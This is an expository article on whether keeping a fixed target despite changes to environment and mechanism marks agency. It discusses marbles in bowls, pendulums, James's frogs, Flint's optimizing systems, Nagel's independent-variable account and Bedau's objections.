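# Invariance of the target under changes to environment and mechanism as a mark of agency

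## The ball in the bowl argument

Invariance of the target is a proposed mark of agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of an outcome. Under this proposal, an agent still brings about the same outcome after someone changes its surroundings, body or inner workings in a way that would ordinarily prevent it. People call humans and other animals agents, disagree about plants, thermostats and computer programs, and don't consider stones agents. The proposal is one attempt to identify the basis for these judgments.

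A ball in a bowl is the usual contrast to an agent. The textbook page *Equifinality* describes a marble that can be dropped in from any angle and takes a different path each time, but always settles at the same spot as long as the bowl stays where it is. Equifinality is the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy's word for reaching one end state by many pathways. Few people would call the marble an agent, and the argument for not calling it one has five steps.

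1. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it returns there after a knock.
2. The ball therefore satisfies any definition of optimization, or of goal-directedness, that asks only for convergence on one outcome from many starting points.
3. Reshape the bowl so that its lowest point lies elsewhere, and the ball comes to rest elsewhere.
4. An agent that had been making for the old spot would still get there, by pushing harder, mending itself or finding another way.
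5. So the mark of an agent is that its target stays the same when its circumstances and machinery change.

Definitions of goal-directedness by convergence are common. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) describes such behavior as reaching the same goal from many different starting states, which a ball in a bowl also does. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) identifies a goal with a stable end state that is far from equilibrium, which a system can occupy only while energy flows through it. The energy condition is meant to exclude the ball. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Heylighen thought a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not display what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness. The energy condition and the invariance argument are thus alternative ways to exclude the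 ball, and the energy condition looks weaker. A candle flame depends on a flow of energy and regains its shape after a puff of air, so it would seem to count as goal-directed. Cool and colleagues make the opposite objection, that the condition excludes simulated systems with no energy variable, however rich their behavior.

### State and mechanism

Knocking the ball and reshaping the bowl are different kinds of interference, and the standard notation for a system that changes over time keeps them apart:

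dx/dt = f(x, p)

The state x is the set of quantities that change as the system runs, which for the ball are its position and speed. The left-hand side is the rate at which the state changes. The function f and the constants p are the mechanism, the rule that gives this rate for every state. For the ball, p includes the shape of the bowl, the friction and the strength of gravity. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that the system moves towards from many starting points, and its basin of attraction is the set of all those starting points. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* gives the example of a freely swinging pendulum, which ends up hanging at its lowest position wherever it began.

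Flicking the ball up the side of the bowl changes x but not p. As long as the ball stays in the basin, the flick only restarts the system from another point, and the ball returns for the same reason it first settled there. Bending the bowl changes p. The attractor and its basin both depend on p, so they can shift, split or disappear, and flicking the ball beforehand won't show which will happen. Convergence is a claim about many values of x under one p, whereas invariance of the target means that the system ends in a named outcome T for every p in some stated range.

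The range of changes has to be chosen carefully, because a system can pass the test without responding to anything. For example, the ball still reaches the bottom if the bowl is painted blue. A fair invariance test therefore uses a change that would have spoiled the outcome if nothing in the system had responded to it. Suppose a robot tends the ball, and write b for the ball's position and r for everything that can vary in the robot. A ball at rest has no net force on it, so F(b, r, p) = 0. Tilting the bowl changes p. If the old resting place is now on a slope, b can keep its old value only if r changes, which means the robot has to lean on the ball. An investigator can therefore find out what adapted by looking for the quantity that changed to keep b constant.

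The result also depends on who names T. A defender of the ball can reply that its target was never that particular spot but "the lowest point", which the ball reaches in both bowls. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and says that an observer can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill, or even of persuading everyone who looks at it that it is a rock. The paper concludes that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed nearly always depends on a reference point that the observer picks arbitrarily. The invariance test cannot supply that reference point, but it can stop people from choosing one after seeing the results, so "target" here means an outcome that the investigator describes before running any test. The target may be a range. Another entry of Principia Cybernetica Web treats a goal as a set of acceptable states, such as a human body temperature of roughly 35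 to 40 degrees Celsius.

In any case, the ball fails the invariance test despite this reply. If a ridge runs across the bowl, the ball stops in the dip behind it, with lower ground just beyond. So an obstacle can keep the ball from reaching "the lowest point", and if its target is instead described as "this spot", the ball misses it when the bowl shifts.

### James's filings and frogs

William James introduced the subject with obstacles of this kind in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it forever, although a short detour round the edge would bring them to the magnet. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if a wall is in the way, he soon climbs it or finds a way round. Similarly, air bubbles from the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface, but if someone inverts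 a jar full of water over the pail, they lodge under the bottom of the jar and stay there. A frog in their place, short of breath, explores, swims back down and escapes round the rim. "Again the fixed end, the varying means!" James writes. He generalizes that when conditions change, inorganic materials produce a different apparent end each time, whereas an intelligent agent changes its activity and reaches the same end.

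James wanted a criterion of mind, and he also proposed an explanation. He thought that in intelligent activity, the idea of the end not yet reached helps to determine what the activity will be. This is a hypothesis about what happens inside the system, and his own best experimental material shows how unreliable behavior can be as evidence for it.

When acid is put on a headless frog's right knee, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is cut off, the frog will often wipe the spot with its left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that a mere trigger mechanism would only have swung the stump through the air, so the movement must have had a purpose. James infers from their practice that a physiologist does not confidently credit the frog's spinal cord with intelligence until the useful result "remains the same when the machinery is altered". This is the invariance test,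 applied to the body instead of the surroundings. Another physiologist, Goltz, extended the test to the brain and found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres would often still get out from under an inverted glass bell.

The frog experiments don't fit the argument neatly. James concedes that the stump sometimes just moves through the air, and his next chapter describes the wiping movements of such frogs as almost like those of a jumping-jack, whose legs twitch whenever one pulls the string. A reflex that moves the right leg first, and the left leg if the irritation continues, would produce the same behavior without any idea of an end. So either a length of spinal cord has a mind, or pursuing a fixed end by varying means is not quite enough to show that something has one. James leaves open whether Pflüger and Lewes had considered everything that bears on their cases.

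According to *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues, 2026), the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1958 that the sign of personal causation is a constant end reached by varying means, and that people must see this pattern to see intention in what someone does. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, quote the remark that under impersonal causation, a wide range of conditions leads to a wide range of effects. Later experiments support Heider's proposal as a description of how people judge. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* reviews these experiments and notes that children and adults treat an unfamiliar object as an agent if it goes around an obstacle to reach a target, but not if it just moves randomly under its own power. But people make such judgments readily. Pohl and colleagues showed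 volunteers short videos of robots that did not look human, and found that any one of five simple cues, including flexible pursuit of a goal, led viewers to ascribe more of a self to the robot. The experiments therefore show that a fixed end helps people recognize agents, which is a weaker claim than that it makes something an agent.

### Flint's optimizing systems

The modern version of the argument takes much of its vocabulary from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that still tends towards the same targets when perturbed. The system is a closed piece of the world that includes the thing that does the work and the thing it works on. A table of colliding billiard balls does not qualify, since moving one ball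 changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, since it takes up a new orbit after a nudge.

A short computer program that searches for the square root of two does qualify. It starts from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it returns to 1.414. If they overwrite it with −5, it settles on −1.414, whose square is also two, so the basin of the positive root has an edge at zero. These changes affect only the program's state. If someone changes the 2 in the formula to a 3, the program goes to the square root of three, just as the ball goes to the new bottom of a reshaped bowl.

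Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large each can be, without changing where the system tends to go. Duality is the extent to which the system can be separated into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. A robot moving a vase is highly dual, but a tree is not, because no part of the tree steers the growth of the rest. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells will make the robot move the vase somewhere else, whereas no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. The tree falls between them, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the genes in all of its cells at once.

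Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. It withstands changes to its position and velocity, but it would stop rolling if it were turned into a cube. Flint then adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would have stopped the ball on its own, but the robot can lift the ball over it. The robot also introduces new weaknesses. Cutting a wire or flipping one critical bit may disable the robot, while flipping the sign in certain calculations would make it carry the ball to the highest point it can find, as competently as before. Flint suggests that this last kind of change, which moves the target but leaves the robustness intact, may point to something close to the concept of an agent.

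Reviewing *The ground of optimization* for the *2020 Review* of the online forum LessWrong, Vanessa Kosoy found its definition less novel than it looked. Kosoy's first objection is that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant. A basin of attraction already contains every point from which the system reaches its target, so a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin cannot alter its tendency to reach the target. Without those words, the definition is the ordinary mathematical notion of an attractor.

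The objection is correct, and it exposes a gap in the comparison between the two valleys. Flint gives both the same basin, the places where the ball could start, and then credits the robot with coping with barriers. But if the system's configuration x includes the valley floor, as it must in a closed physical system, a valley with a barrier is another configuration, and the robot has enlarged the basin to include it. Nothing is then left outside x to be p. A basin in the ordinary sense belongs to one fixed mechanism, so the phrase "despite changes" regains its meaning only after someone draws a line between state and mechanism. That line is not given by nature, so whoever runs the test has to draw it and say where it lies.

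Kosoy's other, more fundamental objection is that an agent can steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome, not just one particular universe, "without knowing in advance in which universe it was placed". Agency is then optimization plus learning. An engineer could cut a separate channel for the ball in each of a hundred differently shaped valleys. The ball would reach the chosen spot in every valley, but only because the engineer knew each valley's shape beforehand. Kosoy would require a single system that could be dropped into any of the valleys and find out for itself where it was. James's frog does something similar when it feels its way to the rim of the jar. A later causal definition of agents uses a related idea, that an agent would have acted differently if its actions had produced different effects.

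Writing about the dangers of AI, Kosoy insists on learning as a criterion because without it bacteria count as optimizing for infection and a warming climate as optimizing for temperature. These dangers have little in common with a machine that learns. A smaller complaint is that a set of target states sorts outcomes into good and bad, whereas agents usually have preferences that come in degrees. The invariance test can still be used if the investigator says in advance how close to the target is close enough.

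### What one can change, and what can respond

"Changing the mechanism" covers very different operations, and a system may withstand one kind but fail under another. An experimenter can change the surroundings, as with the jar over the frog or the barrier in the valley. They can also alter the body, as James's physiologists did when they cut off a foot, or interfere with internal parts, by removing the frog's cerebral hemispheres or cutting a wire in the robot. In some systems, they can change the part that stores the target, such as the blueprint in Flint's example of a crew building a house inside a sealed chamber.

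An agent's target should stay the same when its surroundings, body or internal parts change, but a change to the stored target itself should produce a new target, pursued with equal skill. If someone swaps a building crew's blueprint overnight, a competent crew will build the wrong house and build it well. Keeping to the old plan would suggest that the blueprint had not been guiding the work. The ball cannot show this contrast because the shape of the bowl both sets where the bottom is and drives the ball there, so nobody can change one without changing the other. This is perhaps the best reason for finding talk of the ball's "goal" empty, and it does not depend on how one describes the target.

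Systems that hold on to a target do so in different ways. Compensation offsets a change by doing more, less or something different, but leaves the damage in place, as when the frog that has lost its right foot wipes with its left. Repair restores or replaces the part that changed. If a visitor pulls down some walls of Flint's house overnight, the crew puts up new ones in the morning, and a tree cut off at the base of the trunk sprouts again. Re-planning means choosing a new course of action from information about the changed situation, and Romeo at the wall is a clear example. Compensation and re-planning are hard to tell apart from outside. Pflüger and Lewes took the frog's use of its left foot as a new plan, while the jumping-jack reading treats it as a second reflex. One way to distinguish the two is to keep inventing obstacles. A stock of ready-made responses eventually runs out, so the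 more varied the obstacles a system gets past, the less plausible it is that someone or something had prepared a response to each.

### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

The claim that invariance "marks" agency can mean that invariance is necessary for agency, that it is sufficient, or that agency comes in degrees and increases with the range of changes a system can absorb. People switch between these meanings, but the evidence bears on each differently.

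Requiring invariance for agency rules out the ball, the filings and the bubbles. But agents can break. One flipped bit can stop Flint's robot from working, and fainting doesn't show that a person was never an agent. So the requirement has to be weakened to something like this: an agent whose own machinery is working still reaches its target under at least some changes to its surroundings that would otherwise have prevented it. This is plausible, but much weaker than requiring invariance under changes to "environment and mechanism".

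The claim that invariance is sufficient for agency is harder to defend. Flint's tree grows back after losing its whole trunk, yet Flint classes it as an optimizing system that isn't a goal-directed agent. The headless frog poses the same problem. *A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a general reason for doubt, which is that a system may compensate for disturbances and return to a state that keeps it viable without any internal organization for anticipating anything. It also denies that a target imposed by a designer is enough for goal-directedness, which it says begins with a system that produces and maintains itself. By that standard, even if Flint's robot could get over every barrier in the valley, the goal would still belong to whoever programmed it. Anyone who holds that invariance is sufficient must either reject these further requirements or accept that the tree is an agent.

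If agency is a matter of degree, we don't have to decide whether the tree is an agent. Flint describes a continuous gradient of robustness from the bare ball to the ball with its robot. Cool and colleagues also want a single spectrum, and they want it to include patterns in Lenia, a simulated grid in which one rule updates every cell from the values of its neighbors. Some of these patterns, called "creatures", travel across the grid while keeping their shape. The team blanked out patches of the grid, so that no information from them entered the updates, and started four creatures in ten different layouts, facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blank patches, regaining their shape and leaving on a new heading, though nobody had built in any avoidance. The fourth died when it met them. Cool and colleagues suggest that keeping its shape is perhaps the creature's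 goal, and that the geometry of attractors and basins might yield one measure for creatures, balls and living things, but they leave open whether it can.

Such a measure would have to compare systems that are robust to different changes. The robot can get past a barrier that stops the bare ball, but a flipped bit can make the robot fail, and the ball has no bits to flip. Ranking the two on the spectrum therefore requires deciding how much weight to give a barrier relative to a flipped bit.

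## The ball and the pendulum under changed mechanisms

A bowl with a parabolic cross-section is the easiest to calculate with. Its height V at horizontal position x is

V(x) = k(x − a)²/2

where a is the position of the lowest point and k measures how sharply the sides curve. Suppose the bowl is full of something like honey, so that the ball creeps downhill at a speed proportional to the slope and never overshoots. In suitable units, dx/dt = −k(x − a). The ball's position x is then its whole state, while a and k belong to the mechanism.

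With a = 0 and k = 1, a ball released at x = 1 or x = −2 creeps to 0. If someone slides the bowl until a = 0.3, the ball ends at 0.3, so an investigator who had recorded x = 0 as the target must count a miss of 0.3, the distance the bowl moved. If someone instead leaves a at 0 and doubles k, the ball still ends at 0 and gets there twice as fast. But doubling k only steepens the bowl's sides and leaves its bottom in the same place, so it is not a fair test of whether the target is invariant.

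One rule covers both cases. Write x* for the resting place and p for whichever constant changes, and let subscripts stand for derivatives, so that V_x is the slope, V_xx is the curvature, and V_xp is the rate at which the slope at a given spot changes with p. At the bottom of a smooth bowl the slope is zero whatever the value of p:

V_x(x*, p) = 0

As p changes, x* has to move just enough to keep this true. Differentiating with respect to p gives V_xx · dx*/dp + V_xp = 0, and therefore

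dx*/dp = −V_xp / V_xx

provided the curvature V_xx is positive. For the parabola, V_xx = k. When p is a, V_xa = −k, so the rate is 1 and the ball moves as far as the bowl does. When p is k, V_xk = x − a, which is zero at the bottom, so the ball stays where it is.

The rule also gives an intermediate case. A steady sideways push of strength f adds −fx to V and moves the resting place by f/k. A push of 0.3 shifts the ball by 0.3 in a bowl with k = 1, but only by 0.03 in one with k = 10. A steep bowl can therefore hold the ball almost still by stiffness alone, though no finite k holds it completely. An investigator who allowed a tolerance of 0.05 would pass the steep bowl and fail the shallow one.

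"Stable" can thus mean that an attractor survives a change of p or that it stays in the same place. If V_xx is positive, the attractor survives any small enough change of p: a resting place still exists close to the old one, and a ball released nearby still rolls to it. The resting place stays where it was only if V_xp is zero. The ball's attractor survives very robustly, which is easy to mistake for the ball having a fixed target.

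Larger changes can destroy an attractor. The surface V = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − fx has two dips, at −1 and 1, when f is zero. As f increases, the surface tilts to the right and a ball in the left-hand dip drifts with it to about −0.58. When f reaches about 0.385, the dip flattens out and the ball rolls to about 1.15. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby describes a similar jump in *Design for a Brain* (1952). A ball lies in a valley whose floor slowly rises while the ground beside it sinks. The ball suddenly moves over when the valley floor becomes higher than that ground. Its horizontal position does not change before then, so an experiment stopped early would show perfect invariance.

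### The pendulum

The damped pendulum is a harder case, because it passes many tests that the ball fails. If θ is the angle from the vertical, L the length of the string, m the mass of the bob (the weight at the end), g the strength of gravity and c the friction, then

mL²θ″ = −mgL sin θ − cθ′

where one prime marks the rate of change of the angle and two primes mark its acceleration. At rest both are zero, so sin θ must be zero too. The bob (on a rigid rod, if not on a string) could balance straight above the pivot, but the slightest touch would upset it. That leaves θ = 0, straight down, for every positive value of m, L, g and c.

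Ashby lists things one could change about a pendulum: the length, the sideways speed of the air, the air's viscosity, the position of the support, gravity, the magnetic field, the elasticity of the string and nearby electric charges. Ashby remarks that the list has no end. In a worked example, lengthening the string from 40 to 60 centimeters changes the bob's course. The standard formula for small swings puts the period at about 1.3 seconds before the change and 1.6 after, but the bob still comes to rest at the same angle. Ashby imagines a medieval scientist who sees that the forces vary but always point back to the middle, and who concludes that "the pendulum seeks the centre".

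A magnet is enough to refute the medieval scientist. If a magnet beside a steel bob pulls it sideways with a force H equal to a tenth of the bob's weight, the bob comes to rest where tan θ = H/(mg), which is 5.7 degrees off the vertical. After every knock, it returns to 5.7 degrees as reliably as it used to return to zero. The bob also now fails a test it passed earlier, because its resting angle depends on its mass, which made no difference when nothing was pulling sideways. If someone loads the bob with lead until it weighs twice as much, while the magnet pulls as before, the angle falls to 2.9 degrees.

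The pendulum kept its target at first because of a symmetry. Gravity acts straight down through the pivot, so changing its strength or the length of the string could not move the target left or right, just as doubling k could not move the ball's target.

The case is different if a person holds the 60-centimeter string and wants the bob to hang over a mark on the floor. The magnet pulls the bob about 6 centimeters to one side. The person moves their hand 6 centimeters the other way, and if the magnet's pull is the same there, the bob hangs over the mark again, with the string still slanted at 5.7 degrees. Moving the hand brings the bob back, and a pendulum on a fixed hook has no part that could make this correction.

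### Describing the target

In a one-dip bowl, replying that the ball's target was always "the lowest point" makes the test compare the resting place with itself. While "x = 0" is a fixed number, "the lowest point" is a function of p, and in such a bowl it is the same function as x*(p). The ball therefore passes however someone reshapes the dip.

The invariance test requires writing the description down beforehand, but that does not solve this problem, since one can write "the lowest point" in advance as easily as "x = 0". The description must also use terms that do not depend on the mechanism. A practical check is whether someone with a ruler but no knowledge of the bowl's shape could tell if the ball had arrived. "Three centimeters from the left wall" passes. So does "hanging straight down", which a plumb line can verify, although a plumb line is itself a pendulum and the magnet would also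 deflect a steel one.

A target can move and still be independent of the mechanism. In Ashby's example, a radar-controlled searchlight follows an aircraft as it swerves. A person on the ground can locate the aircraft without knowing how the searchlight works, and if someone cuts a cable, the beam stops following the aircraft. The lowest point of a bowl is similarly independent of the ball, since a surveyor could find it without watching any ball. But if that point is the target, the ball can miss it, as it does when a ridge stops it. To maintain that the ball still reached its target, a defender would have to define the target as "wherever the forces on it balance". Any ball at rest meets that definition, so it describes being at rest rather than a target. A usable description must leave some possible resting places that would count as misses.

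In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau gives a related reason for not inferring a system's goal from its behavior. If the goal were whatever state the system keeps returning to, a faulty system would be directed at the wrong goal instead of failing to reach the right one. The pendulum beside the magnet, for example, would have the goal of hanging at 5.7 degrees.

Another option is to let people's interests select the goal, so that a system is goal-directed only relative to somebody who cares where it ends up. Bedau objects that no system would then have been goal-directed before people existed, and that nobody has an interest in the goals of undiscovered forms of life. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal. These are good objections to the idea that an observer creates a goal by naming it, but they don't apply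 to an investigator who names a possible target as a hypothesis and then tests whether the system holds to it.

### Where the system ends

A second difficulty concerns the line between state and mechanism. Nothing prevents someone from listing the position of the bowl among the quantities of the system and giving it a law of its own:

dx/dt = −k(x − a), da/dt = 0

Under the second equation, the bowl stays wherever somebody leaves it. Sliding the bowl to 0.3 now moves the system from the state (x, a) = (0, 0) to the state (0, 0.3), so it is a push rather than a change of mechanism. Ashby writes that a quantity which stays constant over some period may "be regarded indifferently as inside or outside the system". Treating the bowl's position as inside the system turns a comparison between two mechanisms into a comparison between two starting points.

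The small system, with x alone, returns to one resting place after every push and fails to do so only when the mechanism changes. The enlarged system, which also includes a, has a line of resting places, one for each value of a, so it doesn't converge on a single outcome. After a disturbance, the gap between ball and bowl closes at the rate k, but nothing restores a. So someone who draws the boundary tightly will say that the ball converges but isn't invariant, while someone who draws it widely will say that it doesn't converge.

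Both descriptions agree that the ball ends at 0.3, which suggests a way to state the test without the word "mechanism". The test specifies one quantity, its target value, and a list of disturbances, including some to quantities that nothing in the system restores. The system passes if the specified quantity returns to its target after every disturbance, even though some other quantities stay displaced. The ball on its own fails. If a robot pushes the ball back to 0, the two together pass, although the bowl is still at 0.3. The system boundary now matters in a different way, because it determines which object is credited with passing, and the ball passes only as part of a system that includes the robot.

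The restatement doesn't specify which disturbances to test, and the result can depend on that choice. Suppose the bowl is made of rubber, so that da/dt = −sa replaces da/dt = 0, where s is how quickly the rubber recovers. If someone pulls the bottom of the bowl over to 0.3 and lets go, the rubber springs back and the ball drifts back to 0. This technically counts as a repair, since the system has restored the part that changed. If the person keeps hold of the rubber, the ball stays at 0.3. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) uses the term "clamp" for an intervention that holds a quantity fixed indefinitely. A report on an invariance test should say whether the investigator clamped the change or released it, because a springy material can pass after a release without steering anything.

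Weinberger also shows that the boundary is sometimes set by the apparatus and sometimes chosen by whoever models it. The law PV = kT, with k now a constant, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but does not determine which of them responds to the others. That depends on the container. Heating the gas in a sealed tin raises its pressure, but under a movable piston the pressure can stay the same while the volume grows. The bicycle is a less clear case. Normally the rider's feet drive the pedals, which turn the wheel, but one can turn the bicycle over and move the pedals by spinning the wheel, so what counts as the outside influence depends on how someone is using the machine.

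### Nagel's independent variables

Philosophers came across the ball and the pendulum while trying to describe goals in purely physical terms. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, developed an influential account of this kind in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in lectures in 1977. Tugby explains in *Teleology* (2024) that the account rests on plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to a goal if it can reach that goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it makes compensating changes when something would otherwise have kept it from the goal.

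Nagel made this more exact by dividing the system into parts, each with a state that can vary. When the system is in its goal state, a "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take the system out of that state if the other parts stayed the same. The system is goal-directed if, after a primary variation, the other parts change so that it returns to the goal state or heads back towards it. This definition already contains the requirement for a fair invariance test. It also allows for degrees of goal-directedness, because systems differ in the range of primary variations they can offset. Nagel's biological example, in Bedau's simplified version, is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays near 90 percent. When it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

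A marble in a bowl seems to satisfy the same description. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. A condition for goal-directedness has to exclude things like marbles and pendulums, which return to equilibrium but have no goal, without also excluding kidneys. Nagel did not want to count the marble as goal-directed, because then almost every process would count and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

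Nagel's solution was to require that the variables be independent, meaning that at any given moment, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. The standard illustration is the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine again. Nagel points out that when the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature links the two. The marble's displacement, x − a, by contrast, fixes its restoring force, −k(x − a). Since neither can vary without the other, there is no primary variation for the marble to offset.

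Weinberger shows from the governor's equations that the engine settles at a somewhat lower speed when its load increases, so even Nagel's model example of goal-directedness does not hold its target exactly. Feedback regulators vary considerably in how closely they hold their targets. Nagel's condition also depends on what physicists know. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel required the variables to be unconnected by known laws and thought this an honest admission about the state of science. Nagel said that if the link between governor and engine speed were itself a law of nature, the system could no longer be called goal-directed. That is hard to accept, since the engine would run exactly as before.

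In 1961, however, Nagel had left open whether the distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis, or whether the same system may fall on either side depending on the viewpoint. In the passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel recalls that before Newton, people thought that stones fall and smoke rises in order to reach their natural places.

### Bedau's pendulums

Bedau complains that Nagel never made clear which variables have to be independent, and considers six conditions, S1 to S6, that a defender might try. Most of them fail because a slightly more elaborate pendulum can meet the condition and obviously still have no goal.

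S1 requires at least two independent variables of any kind. Bedau replies with two examples. The rubber pendulum hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the local temperature. The balloon pendulum hangs beneath a drifting balloon, so the pull of gravity varies with altitude. Temperature and air pressure don't follow from gravity, so both pendulums meet the condition. So do most real pendulums, since something besides gravity nearly always affects their length, their mass or the air resistance. A bowl rocking on a pond with a marble inside it also meets the condition.

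In these cases, only gravity brings the bob back, so S2 requires two independent restoring forces. Kidneys and muscles provide two, but so does the magnetic pendulum, which has a steel bob and a magnet directly underneath. S3 adds that the restoring forces must be coordinated, since one might object that gravity and the magnet do not work together. But this excludes the kidneys and muscles, which are no better coordinated than gravity and the magnet because each responds only to the water in the blood.

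S4 instead requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. That excludes every pendulum considered so far, but it also excludes almost everything that does have a goal. A working regulator meets each disturbance with a matching correction, so the two are never independent. Nagel had learned this from another philosopher, Andrew Woodfield, and responded with S5, which requires the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. The idea is that the governor balances the engine because of how somebody put the parts together, and the balance disappears if the parts are taken apart.

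Bedau answers that if the bowl is shattered, the marble no longer returns to anything. Its balance therefore also came from the way the parts fitted together, so the marble satisfies S5. Nagel might have replied that a dismantled governor leaves an engine and a pair of arms that can each still vary, whereas a shattered bowl leaves nothing to restore the marble's position. Bedau's objection survives this reply, because the system can also be taken apart by lifting the marble out of an intact bowl. Any position of the marble is then compatible with any slope of the bowl, just as any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms once the governor is dismantled.

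S6, which comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, rules out a simple and direct causal link between disturbance and correction. Bedau responds by imagining a more complicated pendulum. A steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and all of this hangs from the bob of another pendulum inside a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of the rubber. The causal links are now very indirect, but the contraption is no closer to having a goal.

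### Does invariance do any better?

Bedau tests these devices for plasticity and persistence mainly by pushing them, with gusts of wind or a flick at the marble. But persistence was also supposed to cover changes inside the system and in its surroundings. In that wider sense, the persistence requirement already excludes the simple devices if the target is fixed in advance as a spot on the table or an angle of zero.

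| Device | A change that leaves the endpoint alone | A change that moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Making the sides steeper | Sliding the bowl along |
| Rubber pendulum | Warming the band | A sideways pull on the bob |
| Balloon pendulum | Rising to another altitude | A sideways pull on the bob |
| Magnetic pendulum | Taking away the magnet underneath | Sliding the magnet to one side |

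The magnetic pendulum is the most instructive of the four. Removing the magnet takes away one of its two restoring forces, but the bob still comes to rest in the same place because gravity alone is enough to bring it there. Gravity pulls no harder than before, so nothing has compensated for the lost force, even though the result resembles an animal managing without an injured limb.

The invariance test does better here because it doesn't depend on how the device is built. S1, S2 and S6 require a minimum level of complexity, and Bedau can always add complexity, such as a bridge full of cars, without changing where the bob ends up or helping it resist a sideways pull.

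Bedau's method can also be used against the invariance test. A ship's lamp in gimbals, a set of pivoted rings, is a pendulum that passes the test. It hangs upright while the deck tilts. The tilt is a fair test because it would tip the lamp over if the bearings seized. We can also identify what adapted, since the lamp's angle to the deck shifts to keep it upright.

A bathtub also passes the test. Weinberger borrows the example from Iwasaki and Simon to explain how causes operate in systems that settle into equilibrium. Suppose that the tap delivers 10 liters a minute and that the drain lets out 1 liter a minute for each centimeter of depth. The water then stands at 10 centimeters and leaves at 10 liters a minute. Doubling the size of the drain raises the outflow to 20, and the level falls until it reaches 5 centimeters, where the outflow is back at 10. Someone with a flow meter can check this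 outcome without knowing anything about the tub, and the outflow would have stayed at 20 if the depth had not changed. If someone holds the depth at 10 centimeters with a second supply of water, the outflow does stay at 20, which confirms that the fall in depth was what restored it. Turning the tap up to 12 liters a minute gives the tub a new "target", which it reaches in the same way, like a building crew with a new blueprint.

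The tub's balance depends on its structure as well as on the laws of nature. If its side is cracked, some of the water never reaches the drain. One could object that the tub must balance because water doesn't vanish, so what flows in must eventually flow out. But this objection relies on the distinction in Nagel's fifth condition between a balance due to the laws of nature and a balance due to the system, and it runs into the same trouble as before.

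A better reply appeals to the range of changes a system can handle. The lamp compensates for tilting but not for a weight on one side, and the tub compensates for a wider drain but not for a leak. A person looking after either of them could deal with all four changes. Tugby asks why we shouldn't accept that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile, given that Nagel already allowed degrees. Nagel's worry that the term would apply to everything is much weaker if it applies to different things to very different extents. Some of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, appear to have taken this view, and cited a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass as examples. On this view, however, passing a single invariance test, even a fair one, shows very little, because a bathtub can pass one.

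### Value for something

Bedau draws a more radical conclusion from the pendulums, that no condition on a system's causal workings will solve the equilibrium problem. The marble's return to the bottom is of no value to anything, and that lack is not a matter of causal workings. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble rolling about in a bowl need not benefit anyone.

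Bedau uses "X is good for Y" to mean roughly that Y has interests, regardless of what anyone else thinks of Y, and that X promotes or is part of those interests. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant has no attitude to water. The whirlpool above a bathtub drain also needs water to continue, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off. Bedau treats value as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and adds that the condition may be met if an appropriate person believed or intended the behavior to be of value.

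The main support for this is a thought experiment. In one version, a creature has a marble and bowl as an organ of balance, and stays upright as long as the marble is at the bottom. In another, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how steady it is. In both, the marble moves just as it did before, but it now has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. Bedau considers the objection that the surrounding complexity accounts for the change. He answers that a complicated solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal, so value must make at least part of the difference.

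The example supports less than this. Tugby distinguishes having a function from having a goal: coat pegs and fridge magnets serve people's goals but are far too simple to have their own. The marble in the organ seems to be like the coat peg, with a function but no goal. Bedau says only that it becomes part of a goal-directed system, and that system is the creature, which was presumably goal-directed already.

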